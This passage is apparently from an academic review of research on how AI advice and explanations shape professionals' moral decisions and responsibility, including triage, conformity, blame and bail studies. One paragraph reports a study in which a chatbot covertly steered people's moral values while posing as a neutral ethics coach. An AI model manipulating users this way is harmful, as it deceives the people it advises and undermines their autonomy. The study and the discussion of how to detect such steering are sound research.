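The recommendation had a very large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from adding an argument. Participants apparently noticed the arguments, since they rated ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with one (3.95 versus 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues think people facing a dilemma want relief, take whatever advice they get, and find it plausible afterwards.

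This result fits neither hypothesis well, because bare advice should have had less influence than it did. One possible reason is that most people can already think of the arguments on both sides of this dilemma, so a few more sentences told them nothing new. The study also took about five minutes and nobody's life depended on the answer, whereas a doctor who has to face a family afterwards may want more than relief. Because no group judged without advice, the figures show how far apart the two recommendations left people, but not what people would have judged on their own.

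People's moral judgements can shift even when nobody gives them a recommendation. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked participants 14 questions, gave them a random "assessment" of their moral outlook, and then had them judge who should get a kidney. The assessments contained no arguments for participants to weigh. When the assessment supposedly came from an AI, participants told that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with higher life expectancy. The effect was stronger when the assessment supposedly came from expert psychologists. A triage agent that asks professionals about their values might therefore change those values by reporting them back inaccurately.

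### When reasons made a difference

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people gave plainly wrong answers because everyone else in the room had. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to moral dilemmas. Each of its 165 lay participants considered 18 dilemmas, answering aloud and then on a private form. For 12 of these, participants in the three experimental groups heard a verdict that most people would reject before answering.

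Some participants heard these verdicts from actors on a video call. Others heard them from a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI, though an assistant was playing recordings. Some of those who heard the voice got only the verdict, while the rest also heard one or two sentences of justification, for instance that an option would save more lives. A control group answered without hearing anyone else.

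The researchers measured how far people's answers deviated from a set of reference answers, so a lower number means more conformity. The average deviation was 1.56 when the AI gave only verdicts, 1.23 when it also gave reasons, and 1.12 with the human majority. People conformed significantly more when the AI gave reasons than when it gave only verdicts, and the AI with reasons did not differ significantly from the human majority. But with only about 40 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the two had equal influence.

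The paper's account of this measure is confusing. It describes the reference answers as the control group's, but giving answers close to those of people who answered alone would be a sign of independence. The results make sense only if the reference was the scripted verdicts, which the researchers wrote to oppose the control group's answers.

When participants faced the human majority, 56% of their spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately. The share was only 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it did not. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons had changed people's minds. The low figures do suggest that people were sincere, although hardly anyone would be embarrassed to contradict a machine. The figures don't show how people arrived at their answers, and nobody had recorded a view before hearing the AI's.

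The experiment also does not show that people accepted the reasons uncritically. A reason gives listeners something to assess, which a bare verdict does not, and if they find on reflection that it is a good one, they ought to move closer to the verdict. Venerina and colleagues did not vary the quality of the arguments, so their result is what we would expect whether people assessed the reasons or accepted them uncritically.

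The interviews contain signs of both deliberation and persuasion. One participant had thought an option "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out that everyone involved was in the same position, which sounds like deliberation. Another seemed to defer to the AI, assuming that someone had uploaded all the moral norms into it. Participants who heard reasons did not report significantly more mental effort than those who heard only verdicts, but people are not very good at rating how hard they have thought.

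Reasons may also have worked by making the AI seem less broken. Several people who heard only its strange verdicts decided its developers hadn't finished training it. A sentence about minimising harm could remove that suspicion even if nobody examined the argument. This might explain why reasons mattered here but not in the bridge experiment, where people read a single recommendation that many people would also give. If so, an explanation will have the most influence when an agent recommends something that a doctor would otherwise dismiss as a malfunction.

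### Arguments against one's own choice

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 students and 74 adults aged 65 or over, again lay people, to judge two dilemmas before reading arguments from ChatGPT against whatever they had chosen. One was the bridge dilemma. In the other, someone can pull a switch to divert the trolley, killing one person instead of five. After reading the arguments, about 32% reversed their judgement about the switch and 37% about the bridge.

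People who were less confident in their first judgement, or found it harder to make, were more likely to reverse it. Their general trust in AI made no difference. We would expect roughly this pattern if they were weighing the arguments, since people with weak grounds for their first answer have the most reason to reconsider it. However, in the bridge dilemma, older adults with lower cognitive functioning were more likely to side with ChatGPT, and some of them may have accepted arguments they found hard to assess. Tamura and colleagues also had no group that answered twice without seeing ChatGPT's arguments, so some of the reversals may have had other causes.

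An agent that always argues against a person's view can change many minds without bringing people closer to agreement. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors would choose the younger patient and 40 the older, and a third of each group switches. About 33 doctors change their minds, but the group is now split about 53 to 47. The counterarguments may have made all 100 doctors think harder, or they may have pushed the least certain ones to the opposite side.

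### Does it matter who gives the advice?

In *A moral Turing test*, participants often could not tell whether a person or a language model had written a moral justification, but they agreed more with justifications that they believed came from a person. This suggests that they did not judge the arguments only on their merits.

Advice from an AI can nevertheless be as influential as advice from a human expert. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) had 428 lay people play drone operators who had to save people from toxic gas or shoot down a terrorist's drone over a populated area. An operator might have to choose between an 83% chance of saving 34 people and a 51% chance of saving 87. The second option saves more people on average (about 44, compared with 28). A simulated human expert or AI recommended an option, and participants had 30 seconds to accept or change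 it.

Participants had more moral trust in the human expert (5.00 against 4.46) and more capacity trust in the AI (5.66 against 5.15). Many thought that words such as "sincere" did not apply to the AI. But participants did not follow the AI less than the human. Each adviser helped with four decisions. Reliance on the AI and the human did not differ in the first two decisions, and participants overruled the AI less often in the third and fourth (39% and 38% of the time, compared with 46% and 43% for the human).

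Lower moral trust may have mattered little because the task looked like arithmetic, which people expect machines to do well. Choosing between better odds and saving more lives on average is a moral decision, but an operator with 30 seconds may not see it that way. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend that when time is short, an AI should make clear which value guided its advice.

Later work has found more resistance to moral advice from AI. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* found, in four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, that people were more averse to such advice from an AI than from a human. They were also warier of advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, which aims at the best overall outcome. Even when participants agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser.

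This aversion partly reflects doubts about quality. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people at first preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas. This rose to 47% once they could see that the advice was good, and to 53.7% when they didn't know its source. The aversion is about what people say they want, and it can coexist with the reliance that Tolmeijer and colleagues observed. A doctor could sincerely object to a machine giving moral advice and still follow its recommendation on a night shift.

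### Shared values and shared reasons

An adviser's values may matter more than whether it is a person or a machine. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave people dilemmas about who should get a kidney. Some received recommendations from an AI with values like their own, some from an AI with different values, and some received none. The AI with different values had more effect on decisions overall, but when a person and an AI disagreed, the AI with similar values was more likely to change the person's mind.

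These findings are compatible because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. Suppose a dissimilar AI disagrees with a doctor in 50 of 100 cases and changes her mind in 10 of them, while a similar AI disagrees in only 10 cases and changes her mind in 4. The similar AI changes her mind less often overall, but it does so in 40% of disagreements rather than 20%.

Narayanan and colleagues found that the similar AI's influence came from the values its recommendations displayed, not from people's perception that it was similar to them. A doctor could find such influence hard to guard against, though stating the AI's values openly may help. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied on an AI 20.1% less on average if they had seen a description of its values. But these were writing tasks, and people who use an AI less don't necessarily judge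 its contributions better.

An AI can also match someone's choices without matching their reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and found that they gave different weight to the same facts and reached their decisions in different ways. Two doctors may both give a bed to the younger patient, one because the bed would be free sooner and the other because that patient has had fewer years of life. They would disagree if the younger patient needed the longer stay.

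*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated the two kinds of agreement. Its 121 participants, lay people from the United States and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If a participant valued caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

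| What the adviser shared | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | A friendship lasts better if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

The shares, which cover all eight dilemmas, show which adviser participants would want to ask about a similar decision. Perhaps they liked hearing an unexpected argument made in terms they accepted. But the "shared" decision was the one that fitted a person's questionnaire answers, which was not always the one she would have made. Someone who cares deeply about her friends may still have wanted to stay at home, in which case the adviser that supposedly shared only her reasons also agreed with her decision. The researchers also did not measure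 whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

The preference did not last when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. No adviser was chosen significantly more often than the others. Participants could also refuse every adviser, and did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about whom to let draft a message, and 38% about whom to let act for them. The consulting and acting tasks involved the same six situations, so their refusal rates can be compared directly, but the drafting tasks involved different ones. People may welcome a challenge to their thinking from an AI that they would not trust to make the decision.

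An adviser that starts from a doctor's own values and argues against her choice would make a good devil's advocate. If the results of the kidney experiment hold here, it would also be an effective persuader, and a doctor who changed her mind could not easily tell whether she had deliberated or been persuaded.

The experiments by Krügel, Venerina, Tamura, Tolmeijer, Narayanan and their colleagues, like the one with three advisers, all used lay participants. Experts might be harder to influence. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants who ranked one value well above the other were more likely to refuse an adviser for consulting or drafting, and a nurse who has done triage for years may have similarly firm priorities. But she also bears the burden that, according to Krügel and colleagues, makes people grateful for any advice.

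### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs try to make people think instead of just giving them reasons to read. The simplest is to have the doctor record her decision before she sees the agent's. That way she has to look at the patients herself, and she can later compare her reasons with the agent's.

The evidence from professionals concerns medical questions with right answers. In both studies, participants decided on their own before seeing the AI's answer. The physicians who used CORA still sometimes switched from a right answer to its wrong one, and the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues rarely accepted a correction. Deciding first therefore doesn't guarantee that people will stay independent of the AI or be open to correction. Neither study varied the order, so they don't show what effect deciding first had.

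In the trolley experiment by Tamura and colleagues, a third of participants abandoned a moral judgement they had already made. Asking people to decide before they see the agent's argument also adds a step to every case, and people in a hurry may cling to their first decision. The extra step may still be worth the time for a moral choice, because a doctor who has written down why she prefers one patient can check whether the agent's argument addresses her reason.

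### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. Most systems make a recommendation and then justify it. An evaluative system may help rule out unlikely options, but the expert then chooses which hypothesis to examine, and the system shows her the evidence for and against it. The system need not recommend anything. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion, for which the system would present several plausible diagnoses, each with the findings that support and contradict it.

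*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) built such a system using weight of evidence, a standard statistical measure:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient will need the bed for more than a week. If 60% of patients who stay that long are on a ventilator, compared with 20% of those who leave sooner, being on a ventilator has a weight of log 3, or about +1.10. If 10% of the long-stay patients are under 40, compared with 25% of the others, being under 40 has a weight of log 0.4, or about −0.92. The doctor sees one finding for a long stay and a slightly weaker one against it. The weights can be added (here to +0.18) if the findings are independent within each group.

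In two experiments, people who used this system made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation. They also failed slightly more often to use the AI when it would have helped. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), they took no longer to decide. But in that paper's own experiment, participants saw evidence only on request, made limited use of it, and did not perform significantly better. Making arguments available may not be enough, as the triage study also suggested.

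*From Evidence to Decision* also reports that participants who used the evaluative system focused more on its evidence than on their own background knowledge. That may help someone who knows little about the task, but it should worry anyone who designs for experts, because their background knowledge is the main reason to involve them.

Professionals seem receptive to using an AI to help them deliberate. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied clinicians using a system that predicts the effects of treatments. Those who found it most useful treated its output as additional evidence to consider alongside their own assessment.

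Evaluative AI is especially appealing for moral decisions. If people seize on any recommendation to escape a dilemma, as Krügel and colleagues believe, withholding the recommendation removes that escape. The doctor would see that the younger patient will free the bed sooner, that the older one has been waiting longer, and that both may die on the ward, and she would have to choose between them herself.

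But someone still has to decide what goes on the list. Listing four points for one patient and only one for the other would look very much like a recommendation. Weight of evidence can't solve this problem, because it measures how strongly a finding supports a claim that is either true or false. It can show how likely a long stay is, but not how much a long stay should count against a patient. The display also takes longer to read than a single recommendation, and a busy doctor may not have time.

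### Questions and debate

An agent could also ask the expert questions, such as what the doctor would say to the older patient's family. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view that AI advisers should help people examine their assumptions rather than act as moral authorities. A question seems less pushy than an argument because the doctor supplies the answer herself.

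Questions can persuade too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to act as an empathetic and neutral ethics coach while secretly steering people's ratings of immoral acts. It tried to raise ratings below the middle of the scale and lower those above it. They told it to emphasise serious ethical considerations through questions and comparisons, without stating which way it was steering. The paper reports that these brief conversations produced lasting changes in people's moral values.

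A hospital might not notice such steering. If an agent pushed some doctors up the scale and others down, the average could stay the same, and each doctor would remember only a thoughtful conversation. To detect the steering, the hospital would have to compare the questions the agent asked doctors with different starting views, and check whether each doctor had heard considerations on both sides.

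*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026) studied open debate among 217 university students, who discussed in groups of three whether a self-driving car should put its passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Some groups were all students. In the others, the third member was a language model posing as a person who either sought consensus or questioned what the others said.

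The researchers analysed the discussions as well as the decisions. With a supportive AI, students more often backed up their claims with reasons and acknowledged their limits. With a contrarian AI, they kept discussing a wider range of values, though the effect was modest. Groups with either kind of AI also strayed less from the topic. Yet students' final choices depended mainly on the views they started with.

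This is the best evidence here that an AI can improve moral discussion without deciding its outcome. Counting only changed decisions would have missed the improvement. But the students thought they were talking to a person, and some of the effect might disappear if they knew it was an AI. They were also debating a general rule for cars rather than making a decision while a patient waited.

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose giving such debates a formal structure by building evaluative AI on computational argumentation, in which a program represents arguments and the relations between them, such as one argument attacking another. Several AI models with different sources and styles of reasoning could then debate the options. For the last bed, one model might produce the argument that the younger patient will leave sooner, and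 another might attack it with the news that more beds will open tomorrow. The doctor could see which arguments the news defeats and which still hold. This position paper sets out a research agenda, so it does not show whether people would deliberate better with such a system.

Professionals could also use explanations to deliberate with each other. In another paper, *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues gave 43 people who knew little about AI a set of explanations of an Austrian algorithm that predicts job seekers' chances of employment. They had to decide whether the public employment service should use it. Some groups consisted of domain experts, but participants judged the system as a whole, not individual cases. The explanations helped groups reach a shared understanding and find arguments on both sides. People who worked alone studied the explanations in more depth and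 did better on the tasks, but they missed having someone to discuss them with. A hospital choosing an agent's triage rules could have doctors read the explanations alone before discussing them together.

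## Do explanations change who feels responsible and who is held responsible?

Suppose the doctor follows the agent's advice and gives the last bed to the younger patient, and the older one dies on the general ward. His family wants to know who is responsible. The doctor made the decision, but the agent recommended it, a company built the agent, and the hospital chose to use it. Some researchers hope explanations will make such questions easier to settle, because a doctor who understood the advice can fairly be held responsible for following it. Others fear explanations will mainly help people shift the blame to others.

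### Control and knowledge

Many philosophers set two conditions for being morally responsible for an action, both of which go back to Aristotle. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, apply them to medicine. The person must have had control over the decision or action (the control condition) and must have understood well enough what she was doing and what was likely to follow (the knowledge, or epistemic, condition). Someone who fails either condition has an excuse, unless the failure was her own fault, as when a doctor doesn't know about an allergy because she never opened the patient's file.

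An AI that only gives advice can weaken both traditional conditions for responsibility, which are control over a decision and knowledge about it. Habli and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis every four hours, based on 48 facts from the patient's record. The doctor controls whether to follow a recommendation, but she can't change how the system arrives at it and often can't find out. The system may recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already, because the record lacks some of the relevant information. The developers can't foresee every such case. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions for the system's decisions, which is one form of the responsibility gap. They want people to consider developers and safety engineers,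 as well as clinicians, when asking who is accountable for harm.

The argument that explanations close this gap starts from the premise that a doctor is responsible for following advice only if she had the final say and understood the advice well enough. She already has the final say, but an agent that gives no reasons leaves her without that understanding. An explanation supplies it, so she then meets both conditions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, attribute a similar argument to the philosopher Robbins, who holds that explainable systems keep people in meaningful control and so allow others to trace responsibility back to them.

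This works only if the explanation is faithful and gives her the right knowledge. The knowledge condition also covers likely consequences, and even a faithful feature attribution leaves out what may happen to the older patient on the ward.

An explanation can also make the doctor more answerable without teaching her anything. Before the hospital introduced explanations, she could say that she couldn't have known that the agent counted marital status. Once "marital status" appears on her screen, she loses that excuse even if she never reads the explanation, unless she had a good reason not to look. The professionals in the triage study had a good reason, because their other patients were getting sicker. But a hospital that doesn't accept this reason could hold its doctors responsible for information they never read.

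### Understanding the advice without being free to reject it

An expert can understand advice perfectly and still lack control over the decision. Suppose the explanation shows the doctor that the agent chose the younger patient only because she would leave a week sooner. The doctor thinks a one-week difference is too small to decide between two lives. But the hospital requires the head of department to approve every departure from the agent's advice, and he is in surgery for the next hour, so the doctor follows the advice.

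She bears some responsibility, because she could have phoned another senior colleague or at least recorded her objection. But much of it belongs to whoever made the rule, and a better explanation would not change that. The hospital's managers may meet the two conditions better than anyone on the ward, because they chose the agent, decided how many doctors would be on duty, and had months to ask how the agent worked.

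Lack of time creates a similar problem. According to Habli and colleagues, clinicians who have the final say over an AI's advice can either take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the AI adds little, or accept the advice blindly, which weakens both their control and their knowledge. The clinical experiments suggest that explanations resolve this dilemma only when checking the advice is much easier than deciding alone.

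Even an expert with enough time and authority may see no reason to check an AI's advice when it confirms their first assessment. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which clinicians tended to accept such advice uncritically. This led to errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, and explanations did not meaningfully reduce the problem.

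Omeljančiuk and colleagues therefore treat explainability as only part of what clinicians need to remain responsible. They also want clinicians to have room to deliberate and the authority to override the AI, and they reject any arrangement that forces clinicians to follow automated output. This is an ethical argument rather than an experiment, but it implies that if a hospital wants its doctors to answer for these decisions, it has to give them the time and authority to make them.

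### How an explanation might shift the blame

Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that the explanations a system gives after a decision can make it harder to hold the right people responsible.

They argue that a system that explains itself may look like a responsible agent. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who sees blame as a response to a person's reasons for acting. A system that appears to give its reasons therefore looks like something people can blame. It may also seem to act intentionally and to have been able to prevent the harm. The family might then direct their anger at "the computer" and forget the company that built it, although the computer cannot apologise, pay compensation or suffer a penalty.

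Their other argument is that counterfactual explanations can make an outcome look like something the person affected could have controlled. Some researchers recommend these explanations because they tell people what to change to get a different result next time, but the advice may be useless. Someone refused a loan for lack of collateral may have no way to get any, yet the explanation suggests that they could have avoided the refusal. In the same way, a family told that their father would have had the bed if he had been fitter might take this to mean that his death was partly his own fault.

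Lima and colleagues say much less about expert users, but they suggest that responsibility may shift from designers to users because users are closer to the harm. The argument about false control seems to apply to these experts too. A company could say that its agent showed the doctor every factor it had considered, and that she chose to go ahead. This defence sounds more convincing the more the agent has explained, even if nobody could have read the explanation in the time available.

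One objection is that blame is not a fixed quantity, so a family can blame the agent and still blame the company and the doctor just as much. Another is that people can be wrong about who is responsible, and a court can hold a developer liable whatever the public thinks. Lima and colleagues answer that laws that conflict with public opinion may be hard to sustain, and that public opinion influences how governments regulate new technologies. They would keep explanations, but they prefer models that people can understand directly, because these draw attention to the designers' choices. When a system has to generate explanations afterwards, they want designers to avoid presenting it as an agent, and they want binding regulation to stop designers from escaping responsibility.

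In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) then tested whether explanations affect blame, in three studies with 1,153 lay people in total. In the first, an AI made a harmful decision with or without a simple explanation. The explanation did not affect how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users. When the AI gave an openly discriminatory reason, such as race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more.

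This is evidence against the fear that people will blame a machine more if it explains itself. It also gives little support to the hope that explanations in general draw attention to the people responsible, since only the discriminatory explanations did. Whether participants blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. The evidence is not entirely consistent, since Lima and colleagues also mention an early study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

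The AI in the experiment made the decision itself, so the experiment did not test the situation that matters most to a doctor, in which an expert reads the explanation, could reject the advice, and follows it anyway. The same explanation might affect judgments of responsibility more in that situation, because it would show what the expert knew when she decided.

### What experts feel

Studies of responsibility measure different things: the responsibility an expert feels, the blame that observers assign, and legal liability, which is whether a court can make someone pay or punish them. A doctor may feel responsible for a death even though nobody blames her, and a hospital may have to pay for a mistake even though its staff feel they did nothing wrong. Habli and colleagues point out that either moral accountability or legal liability can exist without the other.

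The best evidence on how responsible professionals feel comes from interviews, none of which compared AI with and without explanations. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany, all of whom used AI. Eleven said that responsibility can't pass from the doctor to the AI. Seven were concerned that AI could make doctors feel less responsible or leave decisions to it.

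Five trainees held both views, which are compatible because one is about where responsibility lies and the other is about how it feels. Dreher and colleagues report that some trainees found decisions easier with an "outside perspective" from a language model, although their professional responsibility was unchanged. A fluent explanation might strengthen the feeling of having consulted someone, but the interviews can't show whether it does. One trainee thought that doctors could really share responsibility with an AI only if its manufacturer accepted legal responsibility.

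Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 staff of one British hospital trust, mostly clinicians but also developers and administrators. Of these, 28 thought clinicians should be primarily responsible for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share responsibility, so at least 11 held both views. A junior doctor worried that if an AI wrongly recommended invasive tests, "patients might blame me, not the system." Another doctor, who couldn't see the logic behind an alert, wanted an explanation partly to be able to answer for the decision, and asked "how do I explain that to my patient?"

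An experiment suggests that working with an AI doesn't necessarily make people feel less responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people took the point of view of a team member in a case of discrimination in a bank's loan processing. They rated their responsibility at 47.81 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 40.81 when it was a human. The effect is small, and it doesn't contradict the German trainees, who were comparing a doctor who uses AI with one who decides alone.

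### Telling doctors who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) told physicians who was responsible and measured how well they did, rather than asking how responsible they felt. They randomly assigned licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the results of 96, 24 per group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if it differed from the AI's. The cases had right answers and were not morally contested.

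The physicians were told at the start how responsibility was divided between them and the AI's developers. One group had full responsibility, and another shared it equally with the developers. A third had "dynamic" responsibility, meaning the system reminded them of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI. The control group had no such arrangement.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
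|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no significant difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that doctors will check an AI properly once they know they will bear the blame. The dynamic group was significantly more accurate than all the others. Confidence was a much worse guide to accuracy in the equal group than in the control group. The equal group was also less accurate than the control group, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

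The dynamic and equal groups both revised their answers more often than the other two groups, and their revision rates did not differ significantly. But the dynamic group ended up with far more correct diagnoses, so it seems to have judged better when to defer to the AI. This may be because of when the reminder appeared rather than how it divided responsibility. A message that simply told physicians to reconsider whenever they disagreed with the AI might have worked as well.

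All four groups saw the AI's rationale, so the experiment can't show how explanations affect responsibility. It is more useful as evidence that what people hear about their responsibility may change how well they use the same explanation. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, but they did ask about credit. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups were less inclined to take all the credit for the diagnoses. If credit and responsibility go together, the most accurate physicians may not have been the ones who felt most responsible. The cases were also invented, so nobody risked a complaint or a lawsuit.

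### What observers blame people for

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 lay adults to judge a fictional legal decision that had gone wrong because the process gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions (100 people per version) and rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were on a scale from 1 to 7.

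| What the AI did | What the human reviewer did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | Assessed the evidence alone | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Gave a recommendation with a rationale | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

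The second version is closest to the position of a doctor with an AI adviser. Its reviewer could read a rationale and reject the recommendation, and so seems to have been able to meet both the knowledge and the control conditions. Participants still held this reviewer less responsible than the one who had assessed the evidence alone, and thought this reviewer had less control (3.94 compared with 5.07).

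Liu and Li can't tell whether the rationale reduced the reviewer's responsibility, because the AI's task and the reviewer's authority changed along with it. To isolate the rationale's effect, they would need a fourth version in which the AI gave the same recommendation without a rationale. The responsibility score also combined blame with judgements about legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors. It measures what lay people think the law should or would do, which may differ from what a court would decide.

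People who follow an AI's advice may be held slightly more responsible than people who follow another person's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equal shares and higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed advice to be selfish, the average score was 37.79 for a human adviser and 35.74 for an AI adviser. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and observers did not punish the decision-maker differently in the two cases.

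These results fit together fairly well. People seem to assign an AI slightly less of the responsibility than they would assign a human in the same role. But as the AI does more of the work, observers hold the person working with it less responsible. The junior doctor who expected patients to blame the doctor rather than the system may be right, particularly in a hospital where doctors visibly have the final say.

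### Recommendations as cover

Experts may also change their decisions to avoid blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied this possibility using about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges could already hear whether a simple formula rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law left the formula unchanged but added a recommendation that low-risk and moderate-risk defendants should not have to post money to get out of jail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

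Albright's model compares what each decision might cost the judge:

cost of leniency = probability of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake

cost of money bail = probability of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose a judge is deciding whether to set money bail, which would have a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail. She counts detaining him as a loss of 4, so the expected loss from setting money bail is 2. If she releases him without it, there is a 25% chance of misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date. She counts that visible mistake as a loss of 10, so the expected loss from releasing him is 2.5, and she sets money bail. Now suppose a recommendation lets her share the blame, which reduces the loss from a visible mistake to 7. The expected loss from releasing him falls to 1.75, so she releases him without money bail, although she has learned nothing new about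 him.

After the new law, lenient decisions increased for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones. Judges already had the risk levels before the law, which suggests that the recommendations did more than convey information. For cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30–40% on a base of 16%.

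The law complicates the estimate because it also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and the range of 4.6 to 6.2 points allows for the rest. Another check looked at people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a formula to see that they are low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

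The study therefore provides strong evidence that recommendations can change experts' decisions without telling them much about the case. The evidence that they do so by reducing blame is weaker, because Albright had data on judges' decisions but not on whether they feared blame. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have followed it because they thought elected lawmakers were entitled to set bail policy. The lawmakers were certainly setting policy, since they recommended leniency for groups that made up about 90% of cases, while judges had previously been lenient in only 32%.

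### Would an explanation strengthen the cover?

Albright did not study explanations, and the other experiments did not test them in this way. There are good reasons to expect an effect in either direction.

An explanation could strengthen the cover that a recommendation gives a judge. If a defendant she released commits a crime, she can point out that he had never missed a hearing and had no other charges pending, which is a more respectable defence than saying that the formula recommended release. An explanation would also make it riskier to depart from a recommendation. An administrator in the British trust told Nouis and colleagues that the trust logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow it. If the log also contained the AI's reasons, a doctor who had overruled the AI before a patient died would have to explain why she had rejected each one.

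But an explanation could also weaken this protection from blame by showing that the expert should have known better. If the list of factors leaves out a threat that the judge heard the defendant make in court that morning, she can see that the recommendation ignores it and can hardly use the recommendation as an excuse afterwards. The finding that people blamed users more when an AI gave openly discriminatory reasons also suggests this. An explanation can even protect an expert who overrules the advice. For instance, a judge who saw that a recommendation rested on Tom Reed's missed hearing could answer critics by saying that he was in hospital that day.

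Explanations most likely increase an expert's protection from blame for following an AI when the reasons look respectable, and reduce it when they look bad. This would give hospitals and courts a bad incentive, because a plausible explanation protects the person who follows it whether or not it gives the AI's real reasons. For example, if an agent favoured married patients but cited length of stay, the doctor would be well protected and an unmarried patient's family would see nothing to object to.

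Researchers could test whether an AI's explanation protects a doctor from blame by describing the same bad outcome to three groups. The first would read that the doctor followed a recommendation given without a reason, the second that it came with a sound reason, and the third that it came with a visibly flawed one. Comparing how much each group blames the doctor would show how much protection each kind of reason gives. Researchers could also give real doctors the same three kinds of advice and tell them that they may later have to justify their decisions, to see whether they seek that protection.

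### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate articles on the people who oversee AI and the people affected by its use. Both articles apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for triaging patients in emergency care and some systems that help judges apply the law.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. These requirements closely match the conditions of knowledge and control. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article sets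 a minimum time for reviewing a case, so a hospital might satisfy much of the wording while giving its doctors thirty seconds per patient.

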